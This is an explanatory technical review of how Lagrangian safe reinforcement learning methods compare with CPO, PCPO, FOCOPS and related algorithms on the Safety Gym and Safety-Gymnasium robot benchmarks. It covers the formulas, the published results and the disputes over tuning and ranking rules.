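# Benchmark comparisons of Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning on Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

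## The problem, the test tasks and the algorithms

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm below a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent (for instance, a program that controls a simulated robot) observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called the reward. Over millions of steps, it learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records collisions and other unsafe events. The simplest way to train on both is the Lagrangian method, which multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

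Researchers have proposed many algorithms that are more elaborate than the Lagrangian method, which is the simple standard baseline. The papers that introduce them usually report gains over this baseline, but researchers disagree about whether the gains hold when it is well tuned. Most of the evidence comes from two collections of simulated robot tasks, Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

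### Reward, cost and the limit

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In these experiments it is a neural network that takes in sensor readings and puts out motor commands. An episode is one run of the task from a fresh start to a fixed end, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Write J_R(π) for the average return of a policy π over many episodes, and J_C(π) for its average total cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

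maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. A policy whose measured average episodic cost is at or below d is compliant. The mathematics is older than deep learning, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the standard formalism for the field. The general framework allows several costs with a limit on each. For their experiments they folded every kind of unsafe event into a single cost with a single limit, and most later comparisons do the same.

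Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on a fixed penalty for unsafe events in the reward. First, nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a one can stop the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training, even if the final policy turns out well. The same three researchers explain the alternative in *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of their task suite, using the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

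In the comparisons discussed here, the constraint applies to the average cost per episode. A policy with no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth has an average of 25, so it satisfies a limit of 25. Stricter constraints can limit the probability of a bad episode, the average cost of the worst episodes, or the cost in every state.

The cost limit applies to the undiscounted total cost of an episode, but the algorithms estimate the consequences of an action with discounted sums, in which a reward or cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ usually 0.99. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one network, the reward critic, estimates the discounted future reward and a cost critic estimates the discounted future cost. If an agent incurs a steady cost of 0.025 per step, the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps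 is 25, while the discounted sum is about 2.5, so readers need to know which sum a published cost limit refers to.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of tasks in which one of three robots moves about a cluttered floor. Point slides on a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, so turning and driving straight both require coordinating them. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do the tasks.

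Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal it drives to a marked circle, which moves to a new place as soon as the robot arrives. In Button it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push it moves a box into a marked circle. The agent is rewarded both for completing the task and for progress towards it, so it gets feedback at every step.

Every combination of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no dangers and serves for debugging. Level 1 has some, and level 2 is dense with them. That makes 27 environments, 18 of which have a constraint. Their names run together the robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1. The dangers differ in how they behave:

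- hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can enter but should not;
- vases are light objects it should not touch or move;
- pillars are fixed obstacles;
- gremlins are moving objects, which appear in the Button tasks, where pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe.

Not everything on the floor counts. PointGoal1 contains one vase that the robot can knock over for free.

The benchmark versions of these tasks assign a cost of 1 to any step with an unsafe interaction, however many objects are involved, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so episodic cost runs from 0 to 1,000, and the usual limit of 25 permits unsafe interactions in 2.5% of steps. Safety Gym supplies the cost signal but leaves the limit to the user. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for their own experiments, and later work, including *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark suite built for speed, has kept it by convention.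 The same limit can require a much larger change of behaviour on a floor dense with hazards than on a sparse one.

The simulator generates a new random layout at the start of each episode, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The agent senses nearby objects through a simulated lidar, which gives a ring of distance readings for each type of object. Random layouts also add noise to the results, because some layouts are harder than others for the same policy.

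### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym is no longer maintained, and support for the software bridge connecting it to the MuJoCo physics simulator ended after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym directly on MuJoCo. It kept the three robots and three tasks but adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them oscillating. Scores on the old and new PointGoal1 therefore come from slightly different robots and are not directly comparable.

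Safety-Gymnasium also adds two robots: Racecar, which steers like a real car, and a four-legged Ant. In Circle, one of the new tasks, the agent earns reward for moving fast around a circle and incurs cost whenever it strays beyond boundaries that cut off the circle's sides. The single-agent comparison covers 40 navigation tasks, which combine five robots, four task types (Button, Circle, Goal and Push) and two levels. The suite also has camera-based, multi-agent and robotic-hand tasks, but these matter little to the dispute over Lagrangian baselines.

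The larger change is the addition of velocity tasks, in which the agent controls one of six bodies common in ordinary reinforcement learning (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer and Walker2d) and earns reward for moving forward. It incurs a cost of 1 at each step where its speed exceeds a threshold. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the threshold is half the top speed an agent reaches after training with PPO, a standard unconstrained algorithm.

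Velocity tasks have no clutter or random floor plan, and the cost depends only on the agent's speed, which it controls closely. Reward and cost both grow with speed, so they conflict in a simple way. In a navigation task, the agent has to find a route to the goal while avoiding objects in an arrangement it has never seen. An algorithm could do well on one group of tasks and badly on the other, and an average over both may hide that difference.

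### How training runs work

All the main algorithms in these comparisons train on-policy. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps, uses that batch to improve the policy, then discards it and collects another. For Point and Car, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps (30 episodes) and trained for 10 million steps, or about 333 rounds of improvement. For Doggo, they used batches of 60,000 steps and trained for 100 million. They repeated every experiment with three seeds, meaning three independent runs that each started from different random numbers. Differences between seeds give some idea of how much of a result is luck, though three seeds are few for judging this.

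A constrained algorithm generally adds a way of handling cost to an existing unconstrained algorithm, called its backbone. The usual backbones are TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). Both limit how much the policy changes in one round, because a batch of experience is reliable only for evaluating policies similar to the one that produced it. TRPO sets an explicit bound on the change and needs second-derivative information to enforce it. PPO gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping its objective, which removes the incentive for large changes.

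To interpret a comparison, readers need to know which base algorithm each method extends. CPO, the best-known alternative to the Lagrangian method, is a constrained form of TRPO. Comparing it with TRPO-Lag, which is TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, isolates the effect of how the constraint is handled. Comparing it with PPO-Lag changes both the constraint handling and the base algorithm, so a difference in results could come from either.

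### The Lagrangian objective

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by charging for any excess over the limit. With a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, define

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

Now suppose that, for any policy, an adversary picks the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy violates the limit, the bracket is positive, and the adversary can drive L down without bound by raising λ. If the policy is compliant, the bracket is zero or negative, the best the adversary can do is λ = 0, and L equals the plain return J_R. Maximising over policies against this adversary therefore rules out every violating policy and picks the compliant one with the highest return, which was the original problem:

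max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

In practice neither side solves its half exactly. The policy takes a gradient step up on L, using PPO or TRPO, and the multiplier takes a gradient step down. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step down of size η gives

new λ = max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)).

In this plain multiplier update, η is the multiplier's learning rate, and the outer max keeps λ from going negative. A negative λ would reward the agent for being unsafe.

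SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, gives realistic values, with a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and, as an example, an average episodic cost of 50. The cost exceeds the limit by 25, so the plain rule raises the multiplier to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876. A unit of cost now weighs almost as much as a unit of reward. If the agent becomes cautious and its cost drops to 15, the multiplier falls to 0.876 + 0.035 × (−10) = 0.526. If the cost then drops to 5, the sum is 0.526 − 0.7 = −0.174, which the rule replaces with 0, and the agent can ignore cost until it next exceeds the limit.

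SafePO does not in fact apply the plain rule. It passes the same gradient to Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and carries some momentum over from earlier steps. Under Adam's usual settings the three updates come out very differently:

| Update | Average episodic cost | λ after the plain rule | λ after Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.001 | 0.001 |
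| 1 | 50 | 0.876 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.526 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.042 |

With a learning rate of 0.035, Adam's first update raises λ by 0.035 whether the cost is 50 or 500. On the second update λ rises again, even though the agent already meets the cost limit, because Adam carries over momentum from the first. With batches of 20,000 steps, the setting Ji and colleagues list, λ needs about 29 updates in the same direction to reach 1, or 580,000 training steps. The same learning rate can therefore describe two quite different algorithms, depending on the optimiser. This also applies to OmniSafe, another implementation, which lets the user choose the optimiser by name and sets λ to zero if an update makes it negative.

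The multiplier affects the policy through the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in the same situation. SafePO computes one advantage for reward and one for cost, subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, and divides by 1 + λ. At λ = 0.876, this puts a weight of 0.53 on reward and 0.47 on cost. The division stops a large multiplier from inflating the policy updates.

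The update rule has two consequences. First, λ responds to violations only after they happen, so a run that starts with a small multiplier will usually exceed the limit early and may then overcorrect. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* lists this overshoot as a problem, along with sensitivity to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate: the agent may earn little reward if they are high and may violate the limit if they are low. Second, if safety and reward conflict, λ stops changing only when J_C equals d. A Lagrangian agent that is working as intended therefore stays around a cost of 25, and noise can determine whether its final evaluation is 24 or 26.

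Two variants recur in the comparisons. The PID Lagrangian, often labelled CPPO-PID, uses a method from control engineering to set the multiplier. The multiplier depends on the accumulated violation, as in the plain rule, but also on the current violation and its rate of change, so it can respond sooner. RCPO (Reward Constrained Policy Optimization) subtracts the weighted cost directly from the reward.

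### The other constrained algorithms

Lagrangian methods are often compared with five other algorithms. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) solves a small constrained problem at every policy update, so it computes a new penalty weight from scratch each time. PCPO (Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization) takes a step that improves reward and then projects the policy back towards the safe set. FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space) solves for the best nearby policy, ignoring whether the network can represent it, and then moves the network as close to that policy as it can. CUP (Constrained Update Projection) also combines an update with a projection, but uses only first-order gradients and avoids CPO's approximations. P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization) adds a penalty for excess cost to PPO's clipped objective and has no separate multiplier update.

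*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) classifies PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, the PID variants and RCPO as primal-dual methods, CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP as convex optimisation methods, and P3O as a penalty method. These categories overlap, since CPO also computes a penalty weight and FOCOPS also uses a primal-dual step. The Lagrangian baselines differ from the other methods in keeping one running weight and adjusting it gradually from measured cost.

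### Task suites and algorithm libraries

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are sets of tasks that simulate the robot and return reward and cost. They contain no learning algorithms. Safety Starter Agents, SafePO, OmniSafe and FSRL are libraries of learning algorithms.

OpenAI released Safety Starter Agents with Safety Gym in 2019. It is the code for OpenAI's own experiments with PPO, TRPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO, and it relies on a version of TensorFlow that has long been obsolete. SafePO came out with Safety-Gymnasium in 2023 and has 16 algorithms, each in a single file to make it easy to read. OmniSafe, from a group at Peking University that overlaps with SafePO's, is a larger modular framework with dozens of algorithms, including some that learn from stored data or from a model of the environment. FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Zuxin Liu and Zijian Guo maintain,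 is a smaller library with an emphasis on speed and tuned settings.

The same name can refer to different algorithms in different libraries. FSRL's PPOLagrangian is the PID version, and it becomes the plain method only if the user sets two of its three gains to zero. A paper that reports beating "PPO-Lagrangian" therefore needs to name the library and the settings to fully identify the baseline.

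### Three positions

One view is that Lagrangian baselines are hard to beat. It dates from the launch of Safety Gym, when OpenAI reported that Lagrangian methods did "surprisingly better than CPO". Its supporters can also point out that the method is simple and works with almost any backbone.

The 2017 paper that introduced CPO had reached the opposite conclusion, and many later papers have made similar claims for newer algorithms. A plausible explanation is that a multiplier updated during training increases only after the agent has exceeded the limit, whereas an algorithm that accounts for the constraint at every update might avoid the violation.

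Others doubt that any ranking is stable. FSRL's developers attribute CPO's failures on Safety Gym to its implementation and settings, and report good safety on most tasks once both are right. Ji and colleagues call the Lagrangian method a dependable baseline, but say its effectiveness relies heavily on its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. If both are correct, a published ranking may reflect the effort spent implementing and tuning each algorithm as much as the quality of the algorithms.

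## The case for Lagrangian baselines

The main evidence that simple Lagrangian methods are hard to beat is still the first large comparison, which Ray and colleagues published alongside Safety Gym in 2019. On all 18 constrained tasks, they ran PPO and TRPO without a constraint, and PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO with the usual limit of 25. Each algorithm used three seeds per task, for a total of 270 training runs of 10 million steps (100 million for Doggo). All five used networks of the same size. The unconstrained agents, included as a reference, earned high returns by acting unsafely, which confirmed that doing the task well does not ensure the robot's safety.

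### How the study scored agents

Besides final return and final cost, Ray and colleagues recorded the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It measures the harm an agent does while learning. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode was exactly at the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate may not distinguish a steady run from one that swings between recklessness and extreme caution.

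Returns and costs differ in scale from task to task, so the study divided each by the result of unconstrained PPO on the same task before averaging:

normalised return = J_R / J_R(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / max(ε, J_C(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = cost rate / cost rate(PPO)

The constant ε, one millionth, prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO finishes a task with an average episodic cost of 125, which is 100 over the limit of 25. An agent that finishes at 35 has a normalised violation of 0.10, and an agent at 25 or below has a violation of 0. Because the formula ignores how far a run falls below the limit, a method whose runs scatter evenly around 25 will have an average violation slightly above zero. Ray and colleagues therefore accept an average violation "within noise of zero".

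Averaged over the 18 tasks and three seeds, the results at the end of training were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed 97 to 98% of PPO's excess cost and lost between two thirds and three quarters of its return. CPO removed 41% of the excess cost and lost 22% of the return. In the example above, TRPO-Lag's average violation corresponds to a final cost of about 27, and CPO's to about 84.

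### The ranking rule

These numbers show a trade-off between return and cost, so whether the Lagrangian methods come out ahead depends on how agents are ranked. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it, whatever their returns. Between two agents within the limit, one dominates if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on at least one. Under this rule, CPO comes last of the three constrained algorithms despite having the highest return. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lag has the higher return and PPO-Lag has the slightly lower cost rate.

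The rule follows from the way the problem is set up, because a designer who would accept more cost in exchange for more reward can choose a higher limit. Someone who sees the limit as a rough target could still prefer CPO, but an agent could gain most of CPO's advantage in return by ignoring the limit half of the time. Based on the averages in the table, an agent that followed TRPO's unconstrained policy in 51% of episodes and TRPO-Lag's policy in the rest would have a violation no higher than CPO's 0.593 and a return of about 0.72. CPO's return of 0.784 is only a little better, and with three seeds the difference could be noise.

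A more serious objection is that the rule ranks a safe but useless agent above a capable one that exceeds the limit. This problem occurs in the results for the Doggo robot.

### Results by robot and by level

| Algorithm | Point: return / violation | Car: return / violation | Doggo: return / violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.436 / 0.975 | 1.158 / 0.909 | 0.688 / 1.513 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.0 / 0.021 |
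| TRPO-Lag | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
| CPO | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit by a wide margin with every robot. On Doggo, its excess cost was larger than that of unconstrained PPO but smaller than that of TRPO, the algorithm CPO builds on.

On Doggo, the Lagrangian methods earned almost no reward; PPO-Lag's normalised return of 0.0 is about what a robot would get by standing still. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and score with Doggo, and constrained agents made progress with the simpler robots, but no constrained algorithm in the study learned to walk safely. The ranking rule still puts PPO-Lag above CPO here. The Doggo tasks, a third of the 18, therefore support the Lagrangian methods only by showing that an agent that achieves almost nothing also commits few safety violations.

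The Point tasks are better evidence. TRPO-Lag had a violation of 0.014 and a return of 0.565 on them, and Ray and colleagues note that Lagrangian agents found compliant policies with worthwhile returns on several of these tasks. Much of TRPO-Lag's lead over PPO-Lag on Point probably comes from the backbone, because plain TRPO also outscored plain PPO by 44%. The two Lagrangian agents kept similar shares of their backbones' returns, 39% for TRPO-Lag and 35% for PPO-Lag.

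Complying with the safety constraint reduced return much more when hazards were denser. TRPO-Lag's average return fell from 0.509 on the level 1 tasks to 0.153 on level 2, and PPO-Lag's from 0.354 to 0.126. These scores are relative to an agent that ignores cost, and nobody knows the highest return a compliant agent could earn on these tasks, so 0.153 might be near the best possible or far below it. Ray and colleagues concluded that stronger or better-tuned algorithms were needed for Safety Gym. Their study therefore supports the Lagrangian methods as the best of three constrained algorithms, but with plenty of room for improvement.

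### Why CPO exceeded the limit

At each update, CPO constrains an estimate of the new policy's cost, computed from data that the old policy collected. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier tasks on which CPO had succeeded. Achiam (2021) retells the study in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. He surmises that the error lay in the estimate itself, because CPO had kept the estimated cost within the limit.

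This would also explain why the Lagrangian methods held up better. They also use approximate policy updates, but they adjust the multiplier based on the cost the agent actually incurs. If an update makes the policy less safe than predicted, the excess cost shows up in the next batch of episodes and the multiplier rises.

Ray and colleagues tested CPO without one part of the original, a learned prediction of how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state soon. In most of the 2017 experiments, CPO added this prediction to the real cost and constrained the sum, which built in a margin of safety. In the two tasks where Achiam and his co-authors tested the margin's effect, it almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO came close to the limit without it. Ray and colleagues did not test whether the margin would have closed a gap as large as the one they found.

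Joshua Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper and the second author of the 2019 study. Authors usually have an incentive to tune their own algorithm more carefully than the baseline. That incentive favoured CPO in this study, but CPO still did worse than the Lagrangian methods. OpenAI nevertheless called the results preliminary when it released Safety Gym.

Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and they warn readers not to treat the results as the best each class can do. They do not say how many settings they tried. According to Achiam's thesis, differences between published deep learning methods often come from subtle, undeclared differences in tuning. That concern applies to this study too, and it matters most for small gaps, such as the difference in cost rate between PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag. Tuning alone seems unlikely to explain why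 CPO's violation was more than twenty times that of either Lagrangian method, though the study cannot rule it out.

### The PID Lagrangian

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) try to correct the plain multiplier's tendency to overshoot. They cite proofs that Lagrangian methods converge to the best compliant policy under certain assumptions, but these proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and this slow change allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. In their experiments, the plain method made the cost oscillate or overshoot on most Safety Gym tasks.

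The oscillation comes from the plain update rule, which adds up past violations. As long as the cost is above the limit, the multiplier keeps growing, even if the cost is falling quickly. It peaks just as the cost drops back to the limit, when the penalty is heavier than necessary. The agent becomes too cautious and the multiplier shrinks, but it reaches its lowest point just as the cost climbs back through the limit, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call this integral control. Their standard remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds two terms.

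After each batch of episodes, the PID Lagrangian computes

Δ = J_C − d

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

I = max(0, previous I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The user chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the plain method, with K_I as the multiplier's learning rate.

The integral term K_I I is the memory of past violations. It keeps the penalty in place once the cost has settled at the limit, where the other two terms vanish. The proportional term K_P Δ depends only on the current violation, so it raises the penalty at once when the cost is too high and withdraws it as the cost comes down. A small example shows the effect, with a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and no derivative term:

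| Average episodic cost | λ, integral term only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

When the cost falls from 50 to 35, the plain multiplier still rises. With the proportional term, the multiplier starts higher and falls with the cost.

The derivative term K_D D responds to increases in cost and can act before any violation occurs. Suppose the cost climbs from 10 to 20 while I is zero. The agent is still compliant, so the proportional term is negative, at −5 K_P, but the derivative term contributes 10 K_D. If K_D is more than half of K_P, the multiplier becomes positive and slows the climb. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never impedes the decrease.

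### The PID experiments

Stooke and colleagues built the controller on PPO and compared it with the plain Lagrangian method in the same code. They used four tasks with different cost limits: PointGoal1 (25), CarButton1 (50), DoggoGoal2 (50) and DoggoButton1 (200). On each task they tried a wide range of K_I values, each with K_P set to 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting. To measure safety during training, they added up the excess cost, max(0, J_C − d), over all updates in a run, so cautious periods could not cancel out unsafe ones.

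With the plain method, a higher K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also reduced the return. The proportional term removed most of this tradeoff. On DoggoGoal2, it damped most of the oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1, which gives a workable range of about a thousandfold. On all four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost for K_I below 0.1, and above that the integral term dominated. On DoggoGoal2, agents with the proportional term also reached combinations of high return and low excess cost that the plain method did not reach at any K_I.

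To find out why a high K_I lowers the return, Stooke and colleagues examined λ/(1 + λ), the share of each policy update that goes to reducing cost. On DoggoButton1, this share swung between its extremes with a plain multiplier and K_I = 0.1, so the agent learned almost nothing about reward in some updates. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady, and the agent could improve its reward at every update.

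On DoggoButton1, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot, whether or not the proportional term was present. In two other tests, the researchers raised the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit.

Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but the multiplier then has to be ten times larger to have the same effect. A multiplier learning rate that works on one task can thus be far too slow on another that differs only in having larger rewards. In another experiment, Stooke and colleagues multiplied PointGoal1's rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, and training went very differently in the three cases. When they rescaled the cost gradient at each update to match the size of the reward gradient, the three sets of curves became nearly identical.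 Without such a correction, using one multiplier learning rate across a whole suite may tune the Lagrangian baseline well on some tasks and badly on others.

Stooke and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art compared with the 2019 benchmark, but that claim is less well supported than their comparison with the plain Lagrangian method, in which only the multiplier rule changed. They did not rerun CPO, they covered four of the 18 tasks, and they gave the agent a larger network with a memory. Their Doggo agents earned good returns where those of Ray and colleagues had earned almost none, but the limits in the main Doggo experiments were two and eight times as high. The larger network, the looser limits or the controller could each have contributed.

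### PID control against TRPO-Lag

Two years later, another group tested the PID Lagrangian as a baseline and found little benefit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, introduced a method for a stricter problem, in which every single episode must stay within the limit. Their agent observes how much of its cost allowance remains and receives a penalty once it has used it up. In an appendix they compare the PID Lagrangian with TRPO-Lag on three tasks, and they report no significant difference "even after significant tuning efforts". The table gives the average task score, for which higher is better, and the average cost:

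| Task | TRPO, no constraint: score / cost | TRPO-Lag: score / cost | PID Lagrangian: score / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 2.89 / 16.18 | 2.96 / 19.21 | 2.90 / 18.24 |
| Car Goal | 2.96 / 19.88 | 2.91 / 16.65 | 2.91 / 13.72 |
| Reacher | −60.85 / 18.15 | −61.15 / 6.44 | −61.17 / 5.68 |

The two Lagrangian methods have almost the same scores. On the two Goal tasks they differ by at most 0.06, while the standard deviations are around 0.5. The PID version had a lower average cost on every task, but on Car Goal its worst 1% of episodes had higher costs, 83 and above compared with about 64 for TRPO-Lag.

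These tasks were poorly suited to showing a difference between rules for updating the multiplier. Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit at roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. On Point Goal, the limit was 20 and TRPO's average cost was 16.18. A multiplier has almost no effect on such a task, so any two update rules will give similar results. The Goal tasks were also simpler than the standard ones, with one unsafe region in a fixed place and episodes that ended once the robot reached the goal. On Reacher, where a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, the limit of 10 did require a change of behaviour, but none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

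The two papers also disagree only partly. Stooke and colleagues mainly claim that PID control reduces violations during training and sensitivity to the multiplier's learning rate. Sootla and colleagues also saw somewhat more stable training with PID control, but found no difference in the agents' final performance after tuning. A plain multiplier with a well-chosen learning rate may finish about as well as a PID controller, but the controller makes a good setting easier to find and keeps the agent safer during training.

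## The case for trust-region, projection and first-order methods

The main objection to Lagrangian methods is that they offer assurance only about the policy they finally converge to, which is inadequate when training takes place on a real machine. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CPO, gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. While it learns, the arm could damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby.

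A multiplier can also lag behind changes in the policy. In the Lagrangian runs of Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its cost limit for about 350 policy updates. It then learned to run, which required a much larger penalty, and the cost rose sharply before the multiplier had grown enough. A large starting value does not reliably prevent this, because the multiplier shrinks while the robot is still slow and safe. On simpler tasks, a starting value of 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but could substantially reduce the return.

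The other complaint is that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to tuning. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) say in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the methods hard to use in practice. The alternative is to build the cost limit into every policy update, so that the algorithm can respond before the agent exceeds the limit.

### CPO and PCPO

To respect a limit in advance, an algorithm has to predict the cost of a policy it has not yet run. CPO does this with data from the current policy, π_k. Let A_C(s, a) be the cost advantage: the extra future cost of taking action a in situation s, compared with the policy's average there. The predicted cost of a candidate policy π is

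J_C(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) × average of A_C(s, a),

where the average covers the situations that π_k visited and the actions that π would choose in them. The prediction ignores the fact that π would also end up in different situations. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting error has a bound, which grows with D(π, π_k), the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. (D is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) TRPO already keeps D below a small number δ, and the policies that meet this condition form its trust region. CPO adds the cost limit to TRPO's problem. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most d and a divergence of at most δ.

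Solving this exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO treats reward and cost as linear in the change of parameters, x, and the divergence as quadratic:

maximise gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g is the gradient of the reward, b is the gradient of the cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d is the current excess cost, which is negative for a compliant policy. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence, also known as the Fisher information matrix. One update then has four steps:

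1. Run the current policy and estimate g, b, c and H from the batch.
2. If some point in the trust region meets the cost limit, compute x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − λb). The number μ sets the length of the step, and λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier. With a single constraint, both have an exact formula.
3. If no such point exists, ignore the reward and take the largest allowed step that lowers the cost, x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b. This is the recovery step.
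4. Shorten the proposed step until the batch estimates confirm that it satisfies the constraints. This is the line search.

PCPO, which Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced, splits the update in two. It first takes an ordinary TRPO step, which ignores cost:

x′ = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) H⁻¹g.

It then moves to the nearest point that meets the predicted cost limit:

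x = x′ − max(0, (bᵀx′ + c) / (bᵀL⁻¹b)) L⁻¹b.

The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. Distance is measured by the change in the policy's behaviour if L = H, and by the change in the network's parameters if L is the identity matrix. The projection always has a solution under these approximations, so PCPO doesn't need a separate recovery step or a line search.

The difference shows up in a toy example with a two-parameter policy and a trust region that is a circle of radius 1. A step (x₁, x₂) changes the reward by 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ and the cost by x₁.

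| Starting point | Update | Step | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | TRPO-Lag with λ = 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | +1.00 | +0.80 |
| At the limit | CPO | (0, 1) | +0.60 | 0 |
| At the limit | PCPO | (0, 0.6) | +0.36 | 0 |
| 2 above the limit | CPO | (−1, 0) | −0.80 | −1 |
| 2 above the limit | PCPO | (−2, 0.6) | −1.24 | −2 |

TRPO-Lag with a multiplier of zero goes over the limit. CPO finds the best compliant step by computing λ = 0.8 from the two gradients. TRPO-Lag with a multiplier of 0.8 would take the same step, so CPO's advantage in this example is that it computes the right weight immediately. PCPO gains less reward because the projection shortens the step. When the policy is far above the limit, CPO can only reduce the cost by as much as the trust region allows, whereas PCPO tries to return to the limit in one update. Its step is then about 2.1 long,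 well outside the trust region, where the linear predictions are less reliable.

### FOCOPS and CUP

CPO and PCPO need H⁻¹b, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The conjugate gradient method approximates it iteratively. FOCOPS and CUP don't use second derivatives.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, begin with the same problem as CPO but let the new policy be any set of action probabilities, whether or not the network can produce them. This version has a solution in closed form:

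π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) × exp((A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / τ),

where A_R is the reward advantage. The temperature τ determines how sharply the policy shifts towards better actions. Suppose a robot has two equally likely actions, a fast one with reward and cost advantages of +1 and a slow one with advantages of −1. At the authors' preferred temperature of 1.5, the new probability of the fast action is 0.79 if λ = 0, 0.5 if λ = 1 and 0.21 if λ = 2.

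FOCOPS then trains the network by gradient descent to match π*. It leaves out states where the network's action probabilities have already moved too far from π_k, and ends the round early once the average divergence exceeds δ.

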